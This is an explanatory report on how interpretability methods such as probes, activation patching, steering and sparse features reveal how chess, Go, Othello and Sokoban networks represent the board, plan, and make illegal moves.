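# What interpretability shows about why game-playing neural networks succeed or fail, and whether it can reveal flexible reasoning

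## Game-playing networks and the methods for looking inside them

Neural networks play chess, Go, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban well, and in chess and Go the best of them are far stronger than any person. Engineers design the network and its training procedure, but the network's method for picking a move comes from training and is encoded in millions of numerical weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out that method from the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding a network's decisions, which is knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other goal such as controlling or improving it.

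Games suit interpretability work because the rules are exact and a short program can compute the true state of the board. Chess also helps because people have long built engines for it by hand, so they know what kinds of reasoning to look for in a learned one, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

A network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The numbers it computes while processing an input are its activations. In a chess network, a layer's activations usually form one vector, or list of numbers, for each square.

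### Three ways to train a player

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that starts from random weights and the rules of the game. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). During play, a separate program called an external search tries out sequences of moves and runs the network on the positions they lead to. This is usually Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of continuations one visit at a time.

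Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule by which the Go program KataGo decides where the next visit goes. At each branching point the search follows the move with the highest score:

V + 1.1 × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + N)

V is the average evaluation of everything explored below the move, P is the probability the network gives the move, and N is the number of visits the move has already had. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 5%. After 64 visits, 60 to the first and 4 to the second, their average evaluations are 0.1 and 0.3. Their scores are then about 0.19 and 0.39, so the second move gets the next visit. Search can therefore overturn the network's initial ranking.

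The program plays both sides of a game to the end, choosing moves according to their visit counts. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring the predicted result v closer to the actual result z, and the move probabilities p closer to the proportions of visits π. AlphaZero minimises (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. A better network strengthens the search, which then gives the network better training targets. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine usually called Leela, uses the same method.

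KataGo adds techniques that make training more efficient. A game yields many searched positions but only one result, so in its main run KataGo at first searched deeply (600 visits) on a quarter of the turns and shallowly (100 visits) on the rest, which produced more finished games in the same computing time. It also has extra outputs, such as a prediction of who will own each point at the end of the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that these outputs speed up training and play no part in choosing moves.

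Through self-play training, the network learns to reproduce in a single pass what the search took hundreds of evaluations to find. Jenner and colleagues report that Leela's network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with the search switched off. They studied the network without search so that any look-ahead they found had to come from the network itself.

A network can also be trained to predict moves rather than to win. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the kind used for language, to continue lists of Othello moves, with each move treated as one of 60 "words". The network receives only these lists, without the board or the rules, and its training penalises it for giving low probability to the move that came next. The larger of the two datasets contains 20 million games in which a program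 picked legal moves at random, so training on it rewards the network for predicting legal moves, regardless of their strength. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) also contrasts this training with AlphaZero's.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban agents learn by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning that they have no explicit model of how the game responds to their actions. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed a network for this task that outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the total reward still to come. Training makes an action more probable when the total reward that follows exceeds the estimate and less probable when it falls short, in proportion to the difference.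 No search program supplies training targets, so if such an agent plans, it must have learned to do so from reward alone.

### From the board to a move

In an invented chess position with White to move, White has a king on g1, a queen on e5, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on a2, a rook on a8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White wins by moving the queen to e8, which at first appears to lose the queen for a rook. Black has to capture it with the rook, and White's rook recaptures with checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. This sequence is the principal variation, the best play for both sides, and it is three plies long, where a ply is one move by one player. If Black's h-pawn were on h6 instead of h7, the king could escape to h7 and the queen move would be a blunder.

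The policy head produces the move probabilities. Leela's computes a raw score, called a logit, for each pair of starting and destination squares, using only the final vectors on those two squares. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities. For the queen move, the two squares are e5 and e8, so information about the pawn on h7 must reach one of their vectors before the last layer to affect the move's score. The value head predicts the result of the game. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes chess networks whose value head averages the vectors of all 64 squares and turns the average into scores for a win, a draw and a loss.

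Information travels between squares in one of two main ways. A convolutional network recomputes each square's vector from a small neighbourhood, typically three squares by three, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Information about a pawn on h7 needs three such layers to reach e8, and information about a rook on e1 needs seven. Silver and colleagues say this design suits Go, whose rules are the same at every point and depend on adjacent points, better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move. Even in Go, the reach is too short for some purposes, so Wu added layers that compute the average and maximum of certain activations over the whole board and feed them back to every point.

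In a transformer, any square can receive information from any other in a single layer. Each square produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update e8, for instance, the layer multiplies e8's query with the key of every square, converts the products into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. This operation is called attention, and each layer runs many copies of it in parallel, called attention heads. Monroe and colleagues add a second term that depends on chess geometry. In one of their examples, the query comes from a white rook on c1. The query-key term picks out important pieces, the geometric term picks out squares a rook's move away, and their sum picks out a pinned black knight on c5.

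Using only their policy heads, without search, a transformer with 191 million weights solved 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles, and a convolutional Leela network with 195 million weights solved 82.1%. The two networks came from different training runs, so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

Othello-GPT is also a transformer, but each of its vectors corresponds to a move in a list rather than a square, so it has to infer the board from the moves. The Sokoban network is convolutional and has a memory. It applies the same layers three times before each action and carries its activations over to the next action.

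### Probes

A researcher uses a probe to test whether a network's activations encode some property, for example whether Black's king has a square to escape to. She runs several thousand positions through the network, stores the vector for the square g8 after, say, the eighth layer, and has an ordinary chess program label each position yes or no. A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the vector and predicts yes when the weighted sum passes a threshold. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of hidden units between the vector and the prediction, so it can detect combinations that no weighted sum expresses. The researcher judges a probe by its accuracy on positions not used to train it.

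High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that a network represents a property. The board determines every property of a chess position, including the best move, so a large enough probe could work out the answer from activations that record only where the pieces stand. *Excess Separability* (2026), reviewing earlier research, makes the general point that an expressive enough probe recovers anything computable from the input. Researchers therefore compare probes with baselines, and they have used several kinds. Li and colleagues probed a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. Linear probes on this untrained network misread 27% to 29% of squares, while always answering "empty" misreads 47%, so a probe on the trained network is informative only if its error rate is below 27% to 29%. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*,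 gave the baseline probe the raw Sokoban board instead of the network's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracted its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real task. They call the difference selectivity. A linear probe that identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy scored 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0 points.

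A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that a property is absent, since the property may be present at another layer or in a form that the probe cannot detect. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that researchers train the probe after the network and separately from it, so the probe's success does not establish that the network uses the information.

### Interventions, and how to measure them

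To find out what the network uses, researchers change activations and watch the output. They often measure the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a given move. A fall of 1 in log-odds divides the odds by e, about 2.72, which lowers a probability of 50% to about 27%, 90% to 77%, and 5% to 1.9%.

Log-odds keep effects on unlikely moves visible. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, report an intervention on Leela that cut a move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The drop is less than five percentage points, but it is 1.79 in log-odds, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 14%. For similar reasons, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends comparing logits, which also reveal components that make the right answer less likely.

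Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from a different input. In the invented position it goes like this:

1. Run the network on the original board, with the pawn on h7. Say that the queen move gets 50%.
2. Run it on the altered board, with the pawn on h6, and save all the activations.
3. Run the original board again, but after one chosen layer overwrite the vector on one square, say e8, with the saved one. Let the remaining layers continue as normal.
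4. Read off the new probability. If it is 27%, the log-odds have fallen by 1, and the vector on e8 at that layer held information about the escape square on which the move depended.
5. Repeat for every square and every layer, which yields a map of where the information sits at each depth.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the direction of the swap matters. Copying an activation from the altered board into the original tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. Copying from the original into the altered board tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the two tests can give different results. Suppose the altered board has the pawn on h6 and also lacks White's rook on e1. Restoring the information about the pawn will not bring back the queen move, because the mate depends on both the pawn and the rook. If two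 attention heads each carry the information about h7, corrupting one may change nothing because the other still supplies it. When researchers disabled the main component in language models, backup components compensated for around 70% of the lost effect.

The choice of altered board also determines what the experiment can find. Moving the h-pawn reveals the parts of the network that handle escape squares, but not parts that respond identically to both boards. To target look-ahead, Jenner and colleagues searched for small alterations that changed the strong network's choice of move but barely affected a weaker network.

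Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and sees how the network's behavior changes. In the example, she might zero the one attention weight through which e8 receives information from h7. Zero is an arbitrary value, however, and may push later layers into a state that never occurs in normal play. Replacing the output with its average over many positions reduces this danger somewhat. If an ablation has no effect, that is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter, because the network may hold the same fact in several directions of the vector at once. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test necessity.

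The logit lens applies the policy head to an intermediate layer's output, skipping the later layers. In the invented position, the top-ranked move at an early layer might be capturing the pawn on g7 with the queen, a greedy mistake. At layer 10 it might be the winning move to e8, and at the last layer a quiet pawn move to h3. This would show that the network ranked the winning move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Training fitted the head only to the final layer, however, so readings from earlier layers may be garbled. Sandmann and colleagues checked their readings by having the layers play one another, and found that playing strength rose with depth.

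Steering changes behaviour by adding a chosen direction to the activations: new vector = old vector + α × direction, where α sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe's weights, or from calculating which change in the activations would most increase some quantity such as king safety. If adding the "escape square" direction on g8 makes the queen move less probable, while random directions of the same length do not, the property affects the choice. Some researchers scale selected weights instead.

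All of these methods except the logit lens need a candidate to test, and single units are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. Sparse features are meant to be better candidates. To find them, the researcher trains an auxiliary model to reproduce a layer's output while only a few of its many units are active at a time. In a common version, the transcoder, the input x gives activations z = Top-K(W·x + b), where Top-K keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. A weighted sum of directions, one for each active unit, then approximates the layer's output. Ideally, one unit is active on g8 exactly when pawns shut the king in.

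A feature can appear to match its label by luck, so the match needs checking. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote an explicit rule for each of a selection of Leela's features and counted how often feature and rule agreed. They interpreted one feature as marking the destination square of the network's top move. It was on such a square 99.2% of the times it fired, and it fired on 78.7% of such squares. A similar feature for starting squares was correct 88.0% of the times it fired, but it fired on only 1.7% of starting squares, so its label is much broader than what it detects. Even a well-labelled set of features is only one possible way to break down the layer.

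### Heuristics, look-ahead, search and planning

A network could find the queen move to e8 by heuristic, look-ahead or search. A heuristic maps visible patterns to a judgement without working out consequences. For example, it might favour a back-rank check when the opponent's king is behind three unmoved pawns and heavy pieces are lined up on an open file. Look-ahead uses a representation of possible future moves, here the recapture on e8, to choose the present one. Search also generates alternative continuations, evaluates where they lead and uses the results to decide which to pursue and which to drop. A network might look ahead along a single line without searching. All three methods produce the same move here, so playing strength can't be used to determine which one the network used.

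Planning is the most disputed of these terms. Bush and colleagues require that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. Guez and colleagues had deliberately avoided conditions on inner workings and identified planning by behaviour. In their view, an agent that plans generalises across a vast range of situations, learns from comparatively little data, and does better with extra thinking time. They asked why a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should not count as planning. But a rich enough store of heuristics might also pass the behavioural tests, at least on levels like those in training, so Bush and colleagues' stricter definition is more useful for understanding what happens on unfamiliar levels.

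### Four standards of evidence

Researchers often claim more about a network's internals than their experiments support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence using the ladder of causation, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals, and argues that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. For game-playing networks, it helps to distinguish four standards of evidence, each more demanding than the last.

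The weakest evidence is that a researcher can decode a property from the network's activations. For example, a probe might use the vector on g8 to predict whether Black's king has an escape, with accuracy well above baseline. This shows that the information is available in that vector, but not that the network uses it.

The next kind of evidence is an effect on the output, where patching or steering the property changes the probability of the queen move. Joshi and colleagues would accept this as evidence that intervening on the property affects the move's probability under the conditions tested, but not that the property is *the* mechanism, since the network may also arrive at the move in other ways and the effect may vanish on other kinds of position.

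A stronger claim is that the researcher knows the computation that produces the property. She can point to the attention heads that carry the contents of f7, g7 and h7 to the king's square, the weights that combine that information, and the connections from there to the move's score. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) come close to this for part of a Sokoban network, whose weights they could read as instructions for extending a path square by square.

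At the highest level, the account predicts successes and failures that nobody has yet observed. Suppose a researcher concludes that the network merely checks for black pawns on f7, g7 and h7. The network should then go wrong when the h-pawn stands on h6 and a white bishop on d3 guards h7. The queen move still forces mate, but the network should score it as a blunder. The researcher can set up such positions and check the network's scores. An account that passes such tests meets Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, while one that fails them is incomplete, even if its patching results were striking.

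### What would count as flexible reasoning

In this report, a network reasons flexibly if it applies the same internal procedure to positions, board sizes, goals or rules unlike those in its training, and uses more computation when a problem requires it. Each part of this definition suggests a test.

The simplest test is to give the network more thinking time. A Sokoban network with memory can process the opening position several times before it moves, and Taufeeque and colleagues cite a 4.7% gain in levels solved when it does so ten times. This test doesn't work on Leela's policy network alone, because its 15 layers perform the same amount of arithmetic however hard the position is. Extra time helps Leela only through the external search.

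Researchers can use larger boards to test whether a network's procedure works beyond the sizes it was trained on. Architecture limits this test too. A convolutional network accepts a board of any size, at least up to its output layers, while a chess transformer with attention terms for exactly 64 squares cannot represent a 65th. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied was trained on 10 by 10 boards. They got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend its paths by 1.4. This result supports their account of the mechanism, but the network needed their change to its weights to solve the level.

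Changing a game's rules is a fair test of flexible reasoning only if the network did not train on the changed rules. KataGo can play on several board sizes and under several variants of the rules of Go because Wu varied both during self-play, so this ability shows the breadth of its training. A sharper test, in a game such as chess, would change how one piece moves and check whether the network's look-ahead changes accordingly.

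Changing a network's goal tests whether it can use its knowledge of the game for something other than winning. For example, an agent might have to push a box to a square that was never a target, or a chess network might have to lose its queen as fast as possible. If the network models how moves change the board and evaluates outcomes separately, it could in principle reuse the model for the new goal, but if its weights combine the two, it would need retraining. Behaviour alone is not enough to tell which kind of network it is, because it might succeed using heuristics that happen to transfer, or fail because of one weak step in an otherwise general procedure.

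## How a network keeps track of the board

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't do this misses a turn. Because discs change colour, the board is hard to reconstruct from a list of moves.

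Othello starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens with C5. This traps the white disc on D5, which turns black, and White can now reply on C4, C6 or E6. A network that kept a record of who placed each disc but ignored flips would still have a white disc on D5. It would wrongly treat B5, D3 and F5 as legal replies and miss C6. Othello-GPT receives only the move "C5", so it has to work out the flip to avoid these mistakes.

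### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random games. Its top-ranked move was then illegal in 0.01% of the positions they tested, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether the network had just memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of the possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

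*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already examined the outputs of chess networks, using prompts whose continuations reveal where the pieces stand. Li and colleagues trained probes on Othello-GPT's internal activations to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabeled at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes mislabeled only 1.7% after the seventh of the eight layers, against 26.2% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT encodes the board in a form that a weighted sum of its activations cannot recover.

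They then edited the network's representation of the board, adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe read the disc on a chosen square as the other colour. The next layer restored the original colour, so they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards. They compared the altered board's N legal moves with the network's top N moves and counted wrong inclusions and omissions. The edits cut the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards cannot have appeared in training, so this is good evidence that the network derives legal moves from the contents of the squares and not from its memory of similar games.

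Whether the code looked nonlinear depended on the choice of labels. In 2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* relabelled each disc "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes then read up to 99.6% of squares correctly, against 75% with black and white labels. For example, after Black's opening it is White's turn, so the black disc on D5 is "theirs". If White's reply does not flip it, it becomes "mine", though it is still black. A linear probe for "black" would therefore have to reverse its weights on every other move, which a single weighted sum cannot do.

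When squares are labelled "mine", "theirs" or "empty", researchers can edit the network's representation of the board by adding one vector at each layer. Adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction to change a disc's owner left 0.10 errors on average, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

Researchers could combine probes and edits to diagnose an illegal move. Suppose the network ranks B5 highly after Black's opening. A researcher can use a probe to read the network's representation of D5. If the result is "mine", she can push the activations towards the correct value, "theirs", and run the remaining layers. If B5 then drops out of the top-ranked moves, the error was in the network's representation of the board. If B5 stays, the error is in how the network works out legal moves from that representation.

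The order of the two steps is less consistent late in the game. The 2023 paper looked for the earliest layer at which the probes read every square correctly and the earliest at which the top N moves were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves often came first. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough, such as checking that an empty square has opposing discs around it. Editing the network's internal board still worked in these positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network seems to use both the board and a simpler rule. An illegal move late in the game could therefore come from the simpler rule even when the internal board is correct.

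Othello-GPT gives more probability to illegal moves as the game goes on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves at each point of 1,000 games and found that the total reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01%, which counts only top-ranked moves, because the network can rank a legal move first and still give some probability to illegal ones.

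Cao and colleagues distinguish three violations: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes on the network's activations can separate legal moves from illegal ones and can also tell the three violations apart. The probes need labelled examples, so Cao and colleagues also tried a measure that does not. They took the distance between the network's activation vectors at successive moves,

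d = ‖z(t) − z(t − 1)‖,

and compared it with the usual distance at that point in 2,000 legal games. They then looked for a change between the four moves before a given move and the four moves starting with it. After an illegal move the steps tend to be shorter than usual. A randomly chosen illegal move scores higher on this measure than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For moves that trap nothing the figure is 76%, and for moves onto occupied squares 60%. This is too weak for a reliable alarm, and Cao and colleagues leave open whether changing these activations would cause or prevent an illegal move.

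### Learning from human games

Li and colleagues also trained a copy of Othello-GPT on about 140,000 games between people, most of them from championships. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and nonlinear probes misclassified at least 9.4% of squares. One possible reason is that strong players reach only a narrow range of positions, which makes their games a poor source for learning the board. Another is that there were too few games.

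Karvonen (2024) tested the second explanation in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, using 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The network learned to predict the text of each game one character at a time. Linear probes on a 16-layer version correctly classified 99.6% of squares as empty or as one of the twelve kinds of piece, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. A network can therefore learn to track the board accurately from human games if it has enough of them.

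The chess network also uses this board. Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted its direction from the activations, leaving the game text unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, the share was low mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. But deleting a pawn on c2 also made the probes' readings of the other pawns less distinct, so an illegal move after an edit may come from the edit itself.

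The chess network also encodes how good the players are. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen steered the network by adding a direction for high skill to its activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised its win rate against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, the rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that random opening moves resemble weak play, so the network predicts more weak play. A network of this kind may therefore make a bad move because it is predicting what a weak player would do, rather than because it misread the board or missed a tactic.

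In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained from scratch on 2,000 random games, the models chose illegal moves between 36% and 74% of the time. When trained on the full set of random games, every model chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Training on ordinary language beforehand often made the results worse.

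Their figures also help to separate the effects of the amount and kind of data. Models trained from scratch made illegal moves 13.6% to 21.2% of the time with 200,000 random games, but only 3.6% to 5.7% of the time with the smaller championship set. Per game, training on human play therefore makes legal moves easier to predict, at least in other human games. But a network could achieve this by learning which moves experts tend to play in familiar positions, without learning the rules well enough to handle unfamiliar ones.

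Yuan and Søgaard also tested the models on two moves in a row, which requires a network to account for its own first move. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 5.5% for models trained on all the random games, and to between 21.9% and 28.1% for those trained on championship games. A low error rate on the next move can therefore overstate how well a network follows the game.

Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by looking for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. The mapped activations were very similar to the other model's. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence than probes provide that the models learned to represent the board. The final layer is poorly suited to this test, though, because two networks that predict the same legal moves need similar information there, whether or not they compute the board in the same way.

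### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT has to combine information about many moves in parallel. It can't update the board after each move, as a person following the game would, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

Finding the empty squares is the easy part, because a square is occupied once its name has appeared in the list of moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* traced this ability to attention heads in the first layer, which copy the names of earlier moves into the current vector. The direction they write is nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862, where −1 is exactly opposite. After this step, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's,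 so the network has an early record of which player made each move.

Flips are harder. The network has a separate direction for discs that the latest move has flipped, and subtracting it makes the network choose moves as if the flip had not happened. The average number of errors was 0.486 with the subtraction and 1.686 without it. But the direction represents only the result of the flip, and the network still has to compute which discs to flip.

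In 2024, a group of researchers proposed that it does so with a "bag of heuristics", meaning a large number of independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board. Their main example is a neuron, or single unit, in the second layer. Its rule is roughly this:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

The rule makes sense because a new disc on A4 often traps the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. All of these discs then belong to the player who just moved, so they are "theirs" to the next player. But the neuron checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied. If A4 was legal because it trapped discs along column A instead, the disc on B4 may still belong to the player to move, and the neuron then pushes the network towards the wrong answer. Later layers usually correct the error, but the network takes longer to settle on the right board.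 If the correction fails, the network could make an illegal move.

This neuron works only on these squares, so the same pattern one row lower needs another neuron, whereas a programmer would write the rule for flips once and apply it everywhere. The researchers found a similar arrangement for legal moves. There are 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, with 15 to 18 for each square. In three of the later layers, neurons that each promote a single move detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a compact general procedure, but they did not need one to explain what they saw.

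Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the sixth of eight, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with their trees' predictions, the network still found legal moves with high accuracy, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

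Singh and colleagues also tested whether individual rules have the effects the trees imply. For example, the square H3 might be legal because of a line of discs along a diagonal or along a row. They ablated the neurons whose trees matched the diagonal and compared two sets of positions. The probability of H3 should fall in positions where only the diagonal made it legal and stay roughly the same where only the row did.

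They ran this test on all 60 playable squares. The results were clearest for the 48 squares outside the central 4 by 4 block:

| Effect of the ablation on the move | Legal through the targeted pattern | Legal through another pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in its raw score | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Cases where it keeps less than 10% of its probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where it keeps less than 1% of its probability | 7.7% | 0.76% |

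The effect is ten times as large for the targeted pattern by the last measure but less than three times as large by the first. In about two thirds of the targeted cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. So the neurons do part of what their rules describe, and other parts of the network contribute. Singh and colleagues mention circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow such local rules. They also point out that a long line of discs may need a rule with five conditions, which a four-question tree can't express.

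This work lets researchers trace some errors to particular neurons. If the network misses a legal diagonal move, they can check whether the neurons for that diagonal were active. If it proposes an illegal move, they can look for a neuron that was active even though its pattern was absent. However, even in layer 5, roughly half of the neurons have no short rule to check.

### Testing the claim of a world model

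Researchers often say that Othello-GPT has learned a world model. This can mean that it represents the state of the game or, in a stronger sense, that it also represents how moves change that state. High probe accuracy seems to support at least the weaker claim, although much of the board can be worked out from the list of moves without accounting for flips.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much. Garg trained ordinary classifiers on summaries of the moves that recorded which player had placed each disc and never simulated a flip. They labelled 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. Garg calls this the floor, because a probe that scores no higher gives no evidence that the network computes anything beyond the summary. The ceiling is 100%, since the moves fully determine the board. A probe's score can then be expressed as a share of the gap between the two:

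share = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Li and colleagues' linear probes for black, white and empty did better on the trained network than on an untrained one, but their 74% accuracy is below the 80% that a simple record of who placed each disc would reach. As a share of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, the probe's score is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1.00 − 0.80) = −0.30. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, the baseline is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, which closes 92% of the gap. This is strong evidence that the network linearly encodes the effects of flips.

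The share also depends on the probe. Garg's nonlinear probe for black, white and empty recovered only 45% of the gap, while Li and colleagues' best one, with an error rate of 1.7%, would recover about 90% by the same formula. A low share can therefore result from a weak probe.

A network's record of the board can be very accurate and still lead to many illegal moves if the errors fall on squares that affect which moves are legal. After Black opens with C5, a record that leaves out flips is wrong only about D5, so it is correct on 63 of the 64 squares (98.4%). Yet three of the five replies that would be legal on that board are actually illegal. To explain an illegal move, researchers need to know the network's accuracy on the squares that determine whether that move is legal, not just its average accuracy over the whole board.

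Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested behaviour over longer sequences instead of using probes. They use a variant of Connect Four to show why checking one move at a time can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 is wrong only when a column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs deep, its next move is valid in more than 99% of states.

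Vafa and colleagues use two tests of whether a network keeps track of the board. The compression test takes two move orders that lead to the same board. The same continuations are legal after both, so the network makes an error whenever it accepts a continuation after one and rejects it after the other. The distinction test takes two move sequences that lead to different boards and finds the shortest continuations that are legal on the first board but not on the second. The test's recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second.

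The copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests. The copy trained on championship games did badly on both, and for most pairs of openings that led to the same board, it allowed different continuations. When Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones, the network trained on random games still produced almost perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. They write that the older measures had rated the two networks about equally. Li and colleagues' figures do show a gap, in both illegal moves and misread squares, but misreading 9% of squares suggests a slight inaccuracy rather than an inability to recognise the same board when different moves lead to it.

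Transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan show a similar pattern. A network trained on shortest routes almost always predicted a valid turn, and a probe could read its current intersection 91% of the time, yet its compression score was only 0.10 out of 1. When random detours replaced 1% of its turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. A network trained on random walks coped much better with detours, but its compression score was still only 0.50. A network can tell different states apart and still fail to recognise that two histories lead to the same state.

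The compression test can also help explain a particular illegal move. A researcher can give the network several move orders that lead to the same board. If the illegal move appears after only one of them, the network probably made a mistake while reconstructing the board from those moves. If it appears after all of them, the fault is more likely in the network's rules for choosing a legal move.

These tests have their own weakness. A network gives every move at least a tiny probability, so researchers must choose a threshold above which a move counts as accepted. Vafa and colleagues used 1% for the taxi routes and checked how much that choice affected the results. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids such a threshold by using adversarial sequences, which are legal sequences chosen to lead the network into an error.

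A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tests a trained network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. The test gives the network many small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed world model and examines how the network extends each one to new cases. In Othello, for example, the labels might depend only on the position of the discs. A network that had organised its knowledge around the board should then give the same label to two move orders that lead to the same position. If it gave different labels, it would be relying on features of the move list, even if a probe could read the board. This is more demanding than measuring next-move accuracy because it tests whether the network can use the board for a purpose other than the one it was trained for.

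### Looking for board properties without labels

Researchers could find the board with probes only after they guessed the right labels. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They resemble the transcoders described earlier, but they reconstruct a layer's activations instead of predicting its output.

Researchers can list the features that a good autoencoder should find in a network trained on a board game, whereas nobody has such a list for language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used networks trained on chess and Othello games to score autoencoders by how well their features captured known properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Their training method, p-annealing, improved both these scores and the standard ones that don't require a list.

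An early attempt to use an autoencoder on Othello-GPT found good features for only 9 of 180 board properties, although probes could read nearly all of them. Another attempt, on a different copy of the network, found up to 30. One possible reason for the low counts is that training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time. It can use one feature for "this square is mine and its neighbour is theirs" instead of one for each square. The features would then describe the board accurately but would not match the properties on the researchers' list.

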